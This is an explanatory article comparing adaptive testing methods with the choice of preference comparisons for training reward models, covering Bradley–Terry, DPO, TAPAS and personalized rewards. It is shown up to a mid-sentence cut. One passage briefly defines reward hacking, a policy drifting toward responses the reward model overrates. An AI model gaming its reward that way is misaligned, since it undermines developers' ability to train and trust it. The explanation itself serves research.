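# Using adaptive testing methods to choose which comparisons human annotators see

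## How adaptive tests and reward models work

In computerized adaptive testing, a computer picks each question based on the test-taker's answers so far. People who answer well get harder questions and people who struggle get easier ones, so neither group spends long on questions they are almost certain to get right or wrong. Reward modeling is a step in training AI language models. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and say which response is better. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives each response a score that predicts human preference. They then train the language model to write responses that score well.

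Adaptive testing and reward modeling come from different fields, but both rely on a limited number of human answers, and in both some questions are far more informative than others. For decades, psychometricians, the statisticians who design tests, have studied how to choose questions. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the corresponding problem for reward models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. With a limited budget, researchers must choose which comparisons to show and which annotators to show them to.

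### The adaptive testing loop

An adaptive test draws its questions, or items, from an item bank. The test's makers have already estimated the items' statistical properties from earlier test-takers' answers, a process called calibration. According to *BanditCAT and AutoIRT* (Sharpnack, Hao and colleagues, 2024), which describes work on the practice version of the Duolingo English Test, calibration usually requires hundreds of responses, unless features of the item's text can replace some of them.

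The computer starts with an estimate of the test-taker's ability, normally the average, and picks an item from the bank to suit it. After each answer, it updates the estimate using all the answers so far and picks the next item to suit the new estimate. It repeats this until a stopping rule applies, for instance when the estimate is precise enough.

The NCLEX, the US licensing examination for nurses, is an adaptive test. According to the *2026 NCLEX Examination Candidate Bulletin* (2026) from its owner, the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), the computer re-estimates ability after every answer and looks for an item that the candidate has about a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item must also keep the examination close to its planned mix of topics, and a repeat candidate must not have seen it in an earlier examination. Everyone who finishes in time answers between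 85 and 150 items. Once a candidate has answered 85, the examination stops as soon as there is 95% certainty that the candidate's ability is above or below the passing standard.

*Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) begins the history of adaptive testing with Alfred Binet's intelligence test of 1905. Computers came in during the 1950s, and in the 1970s and 1980s psychometricians introduced the statistical models that most large adaptive tests still use. The US Department of Defense began work in 1979 on an adaptive version of its recruitment test, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), but according to the official ASVAB website, the new version reached all the military's processing stations only in 1996–97. The website calls it the first large-scale, high-stakes adaptive battery, though the NCLEX, a single examination rather than a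 battery, had switched to adaptive testing in April 1994. The survey also lists the SAT, GRE and GMAT as users of the method, and the evaluation of AI models as a more recent application. In one case, researchers used 100 well-chosen questions to estimate how language models would do on a benchmark of 14,000.

Adaptive tests can use fewer questions, but calibrating those questions requires extra answers from test takers. NCSBN tries out new items on candidates without scoring them, and the military does the same with recruits. An adaptive ASVAB subtest has only 10 or 15 scored questions, but a recruit may also get 15 tryout questions. The Official ASVAB site lists a time limit for arithmetic reasoning of 55 minutes without the tryout questions and 113 minutes with them.

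### Item response models

To pick a suitable item, the computer needs to know how likely a given person is to answer it correctly. Item response theory supplies models for this. They place a person's ability, θ, and an item's difficulty, b, on the same scale, so that one can subtract the second from the first. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then turns the difference into a probability p of a correct answer. Three versions are in common use:

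- One-parameter model: p = σ(θ − b). Items differ only in difficulty.
- Two-parameter model: p = σ(a(θ − b)). The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the probability rises around the item's difficulty.
- Three-parameter model: p = c + (1 − c)·σ(a(θ − b)). The guessing parameter, c, is the chance that someone with very low ability gets the item right anyway.

For a person with θ = 1 and an item with b = 0, the one-parameter model gives a 73% chance of a correct answer. The two-parameter model gives 88% if the item's discrimination is 2, and the three-parameter model gives 91% if the item is also multiple choice with four options, so that c is around 0.25. Zhuang and colleagues describe an item's difficulty as the ability at which a person has a 50% chance of success, which is right only for the first two models. In the third, the chance at θ = b is (1 + c)/2, or 62.5% in this example.

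Sharpnack and colleagues list three assumptions behind adaptive testing: a single number captures what the test measures, a higher ability always means a better expected result, and answers are independent of one another given the person's ability. Adaptive tests also assume that the person's ability stays the same throughout the test.

To see how the loop works, suppose every candidate starts with an estimated ability of 0 and a standard error of 1 (a normal distribution around the average), every item has a = 1 and no guessing, and the bank has items at every difficulty. The computer takes the most probable ability as its estimate.

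| Item difficulty | Answer | New estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | correct | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | correct | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | wrong | 0.44 | 0.76 |

Each answer moves the estimate up or down and slightly reduces the standard error, by an amount that depends on the items.

### The information in one item

Fisher information measures how much one can expect an answer to narrow the estimate of an unknown quantity. For an answer that is either right or wrong, it equals the squared slope of the probability curve divided by the variance of the answer, p(1 − p). In the two-parameter model the slope at any point is a·p(1 − p). The information is therefore

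I(θ) = [a·p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = a²p(1 − p).

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, where it equals one quarter, so an item gives the most information, a²/4, about a person whose ability equals its difficulty. This is why the NCLEX aims for a 50% chance of a correct answer. The maximum is 0.25 for an item with a = 1 and 1 for an item with a = 2. Because answers are independent given ability, information adds up across items, so one item with a = 2 gives as much information as four with a = 1 when all are at their peaks.

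The difference has a large effect on test length. Sharpnack and colleagues note that the variance of an unbiased estimate cannot be smaller than one divided by the total information. Reducing the standard error in the example above to 0.3 therefore requires total information of about 11 (1/0.3²), of which the starting distribution supplies 1. Getting the remaining 10 or so takes about 40 perfectly aimed items with a = 1, or about 10 with a = 2.

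Perfect aim is a lot to ask, and a highly discriminating item suffers more when the aim is off:

| Distance between ability and difficulty | Information, a = 1 | Information, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

When a person's ability is more than about 1.7 from the items' difficulty, the less discriminating item is the better choice. The ability estimate may well be that far off at the start of a test, so an item's peak information is a poor predictor of how much information it will provide. Guessing also reduces information. With c = 0.25, the peak drops from 0.25a² to about 0.155a² because a correct answer may have been luck. The peak also moves to an ability somewhat above the item's difficulty.

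### Training a reward model on comparisons

Developers turned to comparisons because they are easier to get than good examples. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one, and that questions of tone, politeness or safety seldom have a single correct answer. Developers use the comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually starts with a language model already trained on human-written demonstrations. They sample pairs of responses from that model, collect people's preferences, fit the reward model to those preferences and then use its scores to train the language model.

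Both that survey and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same main title, build on the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a reward, r, and that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. These probabilities follow the same curve as the one-parameter item model. Adding the same constant to every reward changes none of them, so annotators' comparisons can determine only relative rewards.

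The reward model itself is typically a pretrained language model with its final output layer removed and a component added that outputs a single number. For each labeled comparison, with preferred response w and rejected response l, the training procedure computes the loss

−log σ(r_w − r_l)

and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average. If the model already scores the preferred response 1 higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the two equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it has them the wrong way round by 1, the loss is 1.31. The push that a comparison gives to the reward difference equals the probability that the model had assigned to the opposite outcome: 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the last. When the model is already ahead by 4, the push is below 0.02. A label that everyone could have predicted costs as much as any other and changes almost nothing.

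If developers keep the language model fixed and fit only the added component, training is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. There are many features (4,096 in LLaMA 7B, an older and fairly small model), so a comparison gives information about many parameters at once, and a matrix replaces the single number a²p(1 − p) as the measure of information.

The Bradley–Terry loss is still standard. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of how to judge websites by interacting with them, keeps this loss and adds a record of the interaction to the reward model's input. The assumption behind the loss is more doubtful than its popularity suggests. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert objects that people's preferences drift during labeling, depend on framing and are sometimes circular. No set of scores can reproduce the preferences of someone who prefers A to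 B, B to C and C to A.

### From reward model to policy

The language model in training goes by the name of the policy. Developers train it to raise its average reward while holding it near a reference model, usually the version from before this stage:

maximize: average reward − τ × (divergence from the reference model).

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for responses have moved from the reference model's, and τ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. A common algorithm for optimizing this objective is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves the policy in small, restricted steps. The reward model is only an estimate, so without the penalty the policy can drift toward responses that the reward model overrates, a failure called reward hacking. The reward model's errors therefore matter most on the responses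 that the policy is becoming more likely to produce, and these may differ from the responses in the comparisons.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. The derivation in Liu and colleagues' survey is short. For any reward function, the policy that solves the problem above has a known form: it multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/τ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this formula gives the reward in terms of the policy:

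r(x, y) = τ·log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the policy directly, with τ now written as β:

−log σ(β·{log[π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)] − log[π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x)]}).

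Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 5. The implied reward difference is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which again corresponds to a 73% chance of the observed preference. DPO is simpler to run than PPO, but it still learns from comparisons and keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. Liu and colleagues judge that an explicit reward model can work better when comparisons are scarce or the preference model is wrong, while DPO suits cases where the policy is flexible enough to represent the preferences.

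### Human annotators and LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that labels comparisons in place of a human annotator. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs from about $1 to more than $10, while an AI label costs less than a cent.

Much open research has switched to AI annotation, unsurprisingly given a gap of a hundredfold or more. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) trained reward models on a typical open mixture of datasets, with roughly 796,000 comparisons. The largest source is UltraFeedback, with 340,025 comparisons that GPT-4 annotated. HH-RLHF, a set of human-annotated conversations, contributes 115,396.

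Leading AI companies still use human comparisons. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* reports that AI-written text has largely replaced human writing as a source of example responses, but that the picture for preferences is mixed. Academic studies find that AI-labeled comparisons perform about as well as human ones, yet frontier laboratories still treat their human comparisons as a competitive advantage. How much of each they use is not public. Among open datasets, the largest recent human collections come from NVIDIA. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 40,000 human-annotated samples covering science, coding and multilingual tasks. Ordinary users also supply comparisons when ChatGPT shows them two answers side by side or when they vote on Arena, a public site for comparing models.

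Human labels are also the fallback where LLM judges have not proved reliable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) covers advertisements placed inside chatbot answers, and strong general-purpose judges did not reliably match people's preferences about them. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, started as the weakest judge. After DPO training on the human comparisons, it performed significantly above the range of the frontier models, which had not had this training, so the preferences could be learned even though prompting alone had not been enough. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) combines human annotators and LLM judges for questions of privacy. People compare responses and note what each one leaked or left out, and in one of the paper's two methods an LLM judge is given those notes when it scores new responses to the same prompt.

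Wasted comparisons are expensive when annotators are paid. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes a small contract as costing about $500,000 and running for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyers expect to throw away a good part of the early batches because of poor quality. Teams also cannot simply stockpile comparisons, because they work best when the responses come from the current model or a closely related one.

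At five dollars each, $500,000 would buy 100,000 comparisons. Suppose the reward model correctly gives one response in a pair a probability p of 0.95 of being preferred. Then p(1 − p) is 0.0475, compared with 0.25 for an even pair, so the label provides about a fifth as much information about the difference in reward. Using only such pairs would require around five times the budget for the same precision. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) shows that, for a learner on a fixed budget, whether preference data are worth including depends on the information gained relative to the cost.

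Choosing close pairs also tends to make the labels noisier. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, kept comparisons on which three LLM votes were unanimous and discarded those that split two to one. Four human annotators then checked 50 pairs of each kind. Where the humans reached a consensus, the LLM label matched it in 77.4% of the kept pairs and 57.9% of the discarded ones. The humans also agreed with one another less often on the discarded pairs. The sample is small, but the pattern is expected. A cheap judge is least reliable on close pairs, which is a reason to send them to people, as Lambert suggests for hard cases. But people also disagree most on these pairs, so a campaign that seeks them out pays annotators for noisier labels.

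## What corresponds to the examinee and the question bank

Anyone applying adaptive testing to preference data first has to decide what the test should measure, and there are two sensible answers.

The examinee can be the reward function. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) describes the usual setup this way, though not in testing terms. Every response to a prompt has a fixed but unknown reward, and each label is a noisy measurement of the difference between two rewards. In this shared-reward mapping, comparisons are the items, and annotators are instruments that record the answers with some error.

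Alternatively, each annotator or user can be an examinee. People want different things, and researchers can measure a newcomer's preferences with a bank of comparisons calibrated on other people. We call this the per-person mapping.

In 2013, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia had already drawn this distinction in *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models*, separating questions that help a group reach a joint decision from questions that reveal what one person wants. In their model, a person's utility for an option has an intrinsic part that is the same for everyone, a part that depends on how the person's attributes combine with the option's, and random noise. The shared-reward mapping estimates only the first part, while the per-person mapping also needs the second. For each goal, they derived a separate rule for choosing whom to ask next, but in their experiments they used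 the joint-decision rule for both, and to their surprise it worked well.

Disagreement between annotators means something different under each mapping. Suppose one annotator's reward difference for a pair is +2 and another's is −2, so each has an 88% chance of choosing the response they prefer. Their pooled labels will split about evenly, and the best-fitting shared reward difference is zero. A selection rule that assumes a shared reward will treat the pair as a near tie, with almost equal scores for the two responses, and may keep requesting labels for it. The per-person mapping also makes the pair valuable, and with better reason, because a single answer does much to distinguish the two people. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal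 answers and another who prefers casual ones. A single reward model scores the two styles about equally and satisfies neither user.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination in a comparison

| Adaptive test | Shared-reward mapping | Per-person mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Examinee | The reward function common to all annotators | One annotator or user |
| Ability | The reward model's weights | The person's weights on a few base rewards |
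| Item | A comparison | A comparison |
| Difficulty | The weights at which both responses score equally | The trade-off at which the person is indifferent |
| Discrimination | How far apart the responses' features are | How far apart the responses' base rewards are |
| Item bank | The candidate pool of unlabeled comparisons | Comparisons with known base rewards |
| Calibration sample | No real equivalent | Earlier users who labeled the same comparisons |
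| Noise in the answers | Annotators' slips and their differences in taste | The person's own inconsistency |

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = w·φ, where φ is a list of numbers that describes a response and w holds the weights. The chance of preferring A to B is then σ(w·d), where d = φ_A − φ_B is the difference in features. Compared with the two-parameter item model, σ(a(θ − b)), w takes the place of ability θ and d takes the place of discrimination a. There is no separate term for difficulty b, so it has to come from the direction of d.

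Suppose the two features are warmth and brevity, and response A is one unit warmer than B but two units less brief, so that d = (1, −2). Someone with weights of 2 on warmth and 1 on brevity has w·d = 0 and is equally likely to choose either response. Someone who weights both at 1 chooses A 27% of the time, and someone with weights of 4 and 1 chooses it 88% of the time. The pair is therefore best suited to measuring people who care about twice as much about warmth as about brevity. That ratio, at which both responses are equally likely to be chosen, corresponds to a test item's difficulty. Doubling both feature differences would quadruple the information at that point, just as doubling the discrimination parameter a does for a test item.

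A comparison gives information only about w·d. People with weights of (2, 1) and (4, 2) are both indifferent to this pair, so distinguishing them requires a pair with a different trade-off, not more repetitions of this one.

Psychometricians already have adaptive tests that measure several abilities at once. Zhang, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys*, used the same idea to shorten surveys by asking each respondent a few questions and predicting the other answers. They call item selection in such tests "exactly analogous" to choosing questions to estimate a user's factors, which are the equivalent of w. Their work also shows when adapting helps. If answers are numbers with constant noise, a question's information does not depend on earlier answers, so the best order is the same for everyone and can be computed in advance. In a logistic model, such as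 the one for comparisons, information depends on p(1 − p), and therefore on the current estimate of the person.

### Where the shared-reward mapping breaks

A test estimates one or a few numbers for each of many people. The NCLEX uses at least 85 items to estimate a single ability. A reward model corresponds to one examinee with thousands of abilities. A campaign of 100,000 comparisons would provide only about 24 labels per weight, even for just the 4,096 weights of LLaMA 7B's added component. The problem is less severe than that figure suggests, because the features overlap and many of the weights matter little, but nobody can devote a hundred items to each weight. If developers train the whole network, the features also change, so an item's properties shift with every update.

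The analogy fails more seriously in calibration. Test makers calibrate an item on hundreds of people because they then use it on thousands more. Under the shared-reward mapping there are no further examinees, and collecting enough labels to calibrate a comparison would also answer it, leaving little reason to ask it again. Campaigns usually buy one label per comparison and rely on the network's features to predict how informative it will be. The same network supplies both the estimate of the examinee and the description of the items, so a gap in its features affects both. If the features do not capture a subtle factual error, the selection rule will not prioritize pairs that differ in that error.

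There is no answer key either. An arithmetic item has a correct answer before anyone takes the test, whereas the campaign is run to find out which response should win. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, note that text generation has no external reward signal, such as winning a game, so developers have to build the reward from human data.

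Unlike test makers, reward modelers can make new items whenever they like. Sampling another response costs far less than a human label, so Han and colleagues propose generating a larger pool and labeling only the most informative pairs. Two responses to a prompt make one pair, and ten make 45. The pool is somewhat less rich than 45 separate items would be, because nine independent reward differences determine all 45 pairs. It also goes out of date when the policy changes, whereas test makers can use a good item for years.

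Timing limits the analogy too. An adaptive test updates its estimate after every answer, but Han and colleagues observe that teams often assemble comparisons in batches in advance, because coordinating annotators is costly. A team with a six-week contract and weekly deliveries can use earlier labels to choose new comparisons only five times.

### The undetermined reward level of each prompt

Comparisons determine only relative rewards, and only within each prompt if annotators never compare responses to different prompts. Adding a different constant to each prompt's rewards then leaves every preference probability unchanged, so more labels of this kind cannot determine those constants, even if they come from more annotators. Suppose the two responses to one prompt have rewards of 1 and 0, and the two responses to another have rewards of 5 and 4. The better response wins 73% of the time in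 both cases. The same labels would be just as likely if the second prompt's rewards were also 1 and 0, or −3 and −4.

Test makers face the same difficulty when two groups take different forms of a test. If one group gets 70% right on its form and the other gets 50% right on another, the second group may be weaker or its form may be harder. Test makers can distinguish the two by putting some of the same items on both forms. Drasgow, Chernyshenko and colleagues (2023) describe using this method for the US military's adaptive personality test in *Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System (TAPAS) Pre-Implementation Documentation*. They calibrated the test's statements on different samples of recruits, and the software set each sample's average trait level to zero, regardless of its true value. So for one large set of statements, they repeated five to seven statements per trait across forms.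 If the repeated statements have an average location of 0.5 in one sample and 0.2 in another, and discriminate equally well in both, adding 0.3 to every location from the second sample puts all the statements on the first sample's scale.

A set of ordinary comparisons has no such common items. In the simplest version of their model, Han and colleagues handle this by convention, making the rewards for each prompt sum to zero. The estimates are then well defined, but a reward of zero means only "average for this prompt". *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which concerns LLM judgments of search results, supplies a real link between queries by treating documents as the examinees and the criteria of a shared rubric as the items. Because the same criteria apply to every query, they can set each query's scale and offset, while the order of the documents still comes from pairwise comparisons.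 Annotators can also provide a link by comparing responses to different prompts, which can also make a label more informative.

How much this matters depends on how the reward model is used. A prompt's constant cancels in the formula for the best policy, which rescales probabilities within each prompt, and when the reward model picks the best of several responses to one prompt. It does not cancel when a developer sets a minimum score for showing an answer to users, or ranks topics by average reward to see where the policy is weak. The reward model still produces numbers in these cases, and a model with shared weights implies a level for every prompt. But that level depends on the assumption that the prompt adds nothing of its own, which comparisons within prompts cannot test.

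### Adaptive personality tests built from pairs

TAPAS, a test that more than two million applicants to the US military have taken, is a working precedent for the per-person mapping. Its items are pairwise preferences. The Army chose this forced-choice format because people can easily fake their answers on rating scales. When respondents to an earlier Army questionnaire faked on purpose, their answers almost stopped predicting job performance. TAPAS instead shows two statements that sound about equally flattering and asks which is "more like me". In one pair, a statement about disliking sloppy people measures orderliness, and a statement about preferring documentaries to other television measures curiosity.

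Each trait needs 40 to 60 statements, which Drasgow and colleagues calibrate individually rather than in pairs. For this, 350 to 500 recruits rate how much they honestly agree with each statement, and another 30 to 50 rate the statements while pretending they badly want to get into the Army, which shows how flattering the statements are. Fifty statements on each of two traits can form 2,500 pairs, and a model predicts how informative each pair will be for a given person. Rules on flattery and repetition narrow these to dozens or hundreds, and the computer picks one of the more informative pairs. This is close to what a reward modeler needs, because nobody can pretest every pair of responses either.

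The model comes from Stark, Chernyshenko and Drasgow (2005), in *An IRT Approach to Constructing and Scoring Pairwise Preference Items*. It assumes that a person considers each statement separately, agrees with it or not, and starts again if the two verdicts match. If P_s and P_t are the chances of agreeing with statements s and t, then

P(s preferred to t) = P_s(1 − P_t) / [P_s(1 − P_t) + (1 − P_s)P_t].

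With chances of 0.8 and 0.6, this gives 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or 73%. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model with the log-odds of agreeing with a statement as its reward. TAPAS assumes that people agree most with statements near their own level, so a very tidy person may reject "my desk is fairly tidy" as too weak. If the reward is instead linear in a person's weights, a higher weight on a feature always makes the response with more of that feature more attractive. Such a model can fit a user who wants answers of about 200 words only if one of its features measures the distance from 200 words.

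Pairs bring back the problem of undetermined levels. If every pair sets one trait against another, the answers can show that a recruit is more orderly than curious, but not whether the recruit is more orderly than other people. Pairs in which both statements measure the same trait at different strengths help determine the level. Simulations in the 2005 paper recovered the parameters accurately when only about 15% of pairs were of this kind. In version 12 of TAPAS, which the military introduced in 2019, 32 of the 170 scored pairs (19%) are.

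*Adaptive Testing with Multidimensional Pairwise Preference Items* (Stark, Chernyshenko and colleagues, 2012) reports four simulations, with up to 25 traits, that measured how much adaptive selection improves accuracy. The gains were comparable to those in ordinary adaptive tests of a single trait. According to the TAPAS documentation, an adaptive test can match a test with twice as many randomly selected pairs, though it should still have at least ten pairs per trait. *Computerized adaptive testing for ipsative tests with multidimensional pairwise-comparison items* (Qiu, de la Torre and colleagues, 2022) proposes other selection methods for tests of career interests, values and personality.

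The halving of test length comes from a simulation, in which examinees answer according to the model. When Drasgow and colleagues checked the model against real answers, they judged the fit to be fair but not excellent, so the reduction may be smaller with real recruits. Reading time is another obstacle to copying the design. One applicant in the documentation took 4.25 seconds over a pair of statements. Two long chatbot answers take much longer to read, and few users would sit through 170 such pairs.

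### Personalized reward models that choose their questions

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, built a system similar to TAPAS for chatbot answers, with far fewer questions. They learn a small set of base rewards from many users' comparisons, and some of these are recognizable, such as formal versus informal or concise versus elaborate. A user's personal reward is a weighted sum of the base rewards, so a few weights describe a new user's preferences. With 40 answers per user, using more than six base rewards brought diminishing returns.

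To choose the next pair, they keep a matrix H that adds up the information from earlier answers, and look for the difference in base rewards d that maximizes dᵀH⁻¹d, the uncertainty about the pair's reward difference. Suppose there are two base rewards and H starts as the identity matrix. The user first compares two responses that are equally likely to be chosen and differ by 1 in the first base reward only, which adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the first diagonal entry of H. Another such pair would now score 1/1.25 = 0.8, while a pair that differs by 1 in only the second base reward would score 1, so it comes next. Unlike item information, this score doesn't include p(1 − p) for the new pair, so a pair with a predictable answer can still rank high. Once they have the best direction, they have a language model write two responses that differ in that direction, instead of searching a bank for such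 a pair.

In experiments that mostly used LLMs to simulate users, 15 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 random ones. The researchers then recruited 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of answers. They used the first 15 choices to estimate each volunteer's weights. In the last 15, volunteers chose between a personalized answer and GPT-4o's default, and they preferred the personalized one 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This is decent evidence that a few comparisons are enough to personalize a chatbot, but the trial didn't test whether adaptively chosen questions work better than random ones.

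Fifteen questions for about six weights is a quarter as many per weight as the TAPAS documentation recommends per trait. The stakes are lower for a chatbot, which only has to write somewhat better answers on average, while the military may turn an applicant away because of a score. Still, Lee and colleagues object that methods like this one produce a single set of weights per user and cannot indicate how unreliable those weights are. Users in PRISM, a dataset of real people's preferences among chatbot answers, have only 5.7 conversations on average. TAPAS reports a standard error for every trait, calculated by simulating 50 sets of answers from the final scores and scoring them. Lee and colleagues represent each user as a probability distribution. Their method predicted preferences better than Shenfeld and colleagues' on three benchmarks, but it uses the comparisons it is given and does not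 choose questions.

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, do choose which questions to ask, but they ask users directly about criteria, such as how much detail they want, instead of showing them pairs of responses. Their program first learns from complete profiles which preferences go together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. It then asks each new user about five of 15 criteria and predicts the rest. With simulated users, who each cared about only two to four criteria, the final answers matched users' preferences at a rate of 80.8%, compared with 68.5% for a questioner trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the gain came from learning which preferences go together. Choosing the questions adaptively saved about one question per user.

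A saving of one question is much less than the 25 or more in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, though with only five questions to ask, few could be saved. If most of the benefit comes from the population model, the calibration sample matters more than the selection rule, and good calibration samples are rare. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that in most preference datasets, several users do not label the same pair, so differences between people cannot be separated from differences between pairs. PRISM's design rules out such overlap, so they used LLMs to simulate the missing annotators until every prompt had 50 users' preferences. The Army, by contrast, could send its statements to several hundred recruits at a time. Nobody has yet collected a large set of overlapping human labels on chatbot answers for this purpose, and Shenfeld and colleagues name collecting one as an important goal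 for future work.

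## Scoring candidate comparisons by the information they carry

Once the examinee and the items are defined, a campaign needs a rule for ranking the candidate pool. Psychometricians have several rules that use the current estimate of ability to score every unused item, and the computer asks the item with the best score. Most of this carries over to comparisons with little change, except the advice to ask questions that people get right half the time, which suits some comparisons but fails badly for others.

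### Selection rules for one ability

The standard rule is to choose the question with the most Fisher information, a²p(1 − p). Test makers had used it for decades before Kim, Ahn and Min (2025) proved, in *On the Optimality of Tracking Fisher Information in Adaptive Testing*, that no other rule does better in the long run for a single ability. They count a test as a failure if the final estimate is more than ε from the true ability. For small ε and large T, the lowest achievable chance of failure after T questions shrinks roughly as e^(−T·I·ε²/2), where I is the information in the best possible question for that person. Choosing the question that looks most informative at the current estimate achieves this rate. In a logistic model, that is the question with a 50% chance of a correct answer. Questions with an 80% chance give 0.16 units of information instead of 0.25, so a test made up of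 them needs about 56% more questions to reach the same chance of failure.

The proof was difficult because choosing good questions requires a good estimate, which itself depends on having asked good questions. Kim and colleagues solved this by dividing the test into two stages. The early answers bring the estimate within √ε of the truth, and from then on the questions are close enough to ideal for the error to shrink at nearly the best rate. They assume that the tester knows the exact shape of the response curve and can ask a question of any difficulty within some range, but real item banks have gaps and nobody knows the curve exactly.

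Fisher information describes an item only at the current ability estimate, while Kullback–Leibler information covers a range of abilities around it. Kullback–Leibler information adds up how much the item's answer probabilities at each ability in the range differ from those at the estimate. According to Zhuang and colleagues, the range extends 3/√t on either side of the estimate after t answers, so it narrows from 3 after the first answer to 0.3 after the hundredth.

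The two measures can rank items differently. Suppose the estimate is 0 and the choice is between an item with a = 1 and b = 0 and one with a = 2 and b = 1.4. Fisher information is higher for the first item (0.25 versus 0.22). After a single answer, Kullback–Leibler information is higher for the second (3.0 versus 1.9), because that item is much better at distinguishing a person at 0 from a person at 2 or 3. After 100 answers, abilities that high are outside the range, and the first item scores higher on both measures.

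To choose an item by expected posterior variance, the computer calculates what the variance of the ability estimate would be after a correct answer and after a wrong one, then averages the two, weighted by the predicted probability of each answer. It asks the item with the lowest average. If ability starts with a variance of 1, an item with a = 1 at average difficulty would leave a variance of 0.83, and one with a = 2 would leave 0.63. This rule takes more computation because each candidate item requires two trial updates.

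### Several abilities and greedy selection

When a test measures several abilities, each item's information is a matrix, and the inverse of the sum of these matrices approximates the variances and covariances of the ability estimates. Ranking items requires reducing the summed matrix to a single number. D-optimality maximizes its determinant, which minimizes the volume of the region of plausible abilities. A-optimality minimizes the sum of the variances. E-optimality improves the estimate of whichever combination of abilities the test has measured least precisely.

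All of these rules are normally greedy, because they choose the item that helps most right now. It isn't obvious that this works with several abilities. *Globally-Optimal Greedy Experiment Selection for Active Sequential Estimation* (Li and Zhao, 2024) gives an example with two abilities and three kinds of item. One kind depends on the first ability, one on the second, and one on the second plus half the first. Items of a single kind can't determine both abilities, however many are used, and the best mixture of kinds depends on the abilities, which are unknown.

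Li and Zhao prove that under greedy selection the share of each kind of item still converges to the ideal share. They also prove that the estimates converge to the truth and that their errors become normally distributed. If the criterion matches the way errors count (A-optimality for squared error, for instance), the error approaches the theoretical minimum for unbiased estimates as the test gets longer. The rule needs no separate exploration phase. When the answers so far provide little information about some combination of abilities, its variance stays large compared with the others, so an item that measures it eventually gets the highest score.

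These results also cover Bradley–Terry comparisons among a fixed set of objects, and generalized linear models, including reward models with fixed features. But they assume that the model is correct, that the same question can be asked repeatedly, and that the number of answers grows without limit while the number of parameters stays fixed. A campaign that sends out 100,000 different comparisons in weekly batches to estimate 4,096 weights is far from meeting these conditions. The theorems are a good reason to try greedy selection, but they don't show how many labels it would save.

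### The information matrix for comparisons

For a linear reward model, the matrix takes only a few steps to derive. As before, w holds the weights, d is the difference between the two responses' features, and p = σ(w·d) is the chance that the annotator prefers A. Let y be 1 if the annotator chooses A and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the label is

y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p),

and its gradient with respect to w is (y − p)·d. Fisher information is the expected outer product of this gradient with itself. Only y is random, and the expected value of (y − p)² is p(1 − p), so one comparison contributes

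p(1 − p)·ddᵀ,

where ddᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of d. Labels are independent given w, so the matrix for a set of comparisons is the sum

M = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)·dᵢdᵢᵀ.

Both Liu and colleagues and Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use this matrix to decide which comparisons to label.

For the earlier pair that trades warmth against brevity, with d = (1, −2) and weights of (2, 1), p is one half and the matrix has rows (0.25, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1). Its determinant is zero, because one comparison can't determine two weights. Adding a comparison with d = (1, 1) raises the determinant to 0.10, even though the model already gives one response a 95% chance of winning. Adding a near tie with d = (1.1, −2) instead raises it to only 0.0025, because the near tie measures almost the same trade-off as the first comparison, even though its label is far less predictable.

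A standard identity shows what D-optimal selection rewards. If M already has an inverse, then

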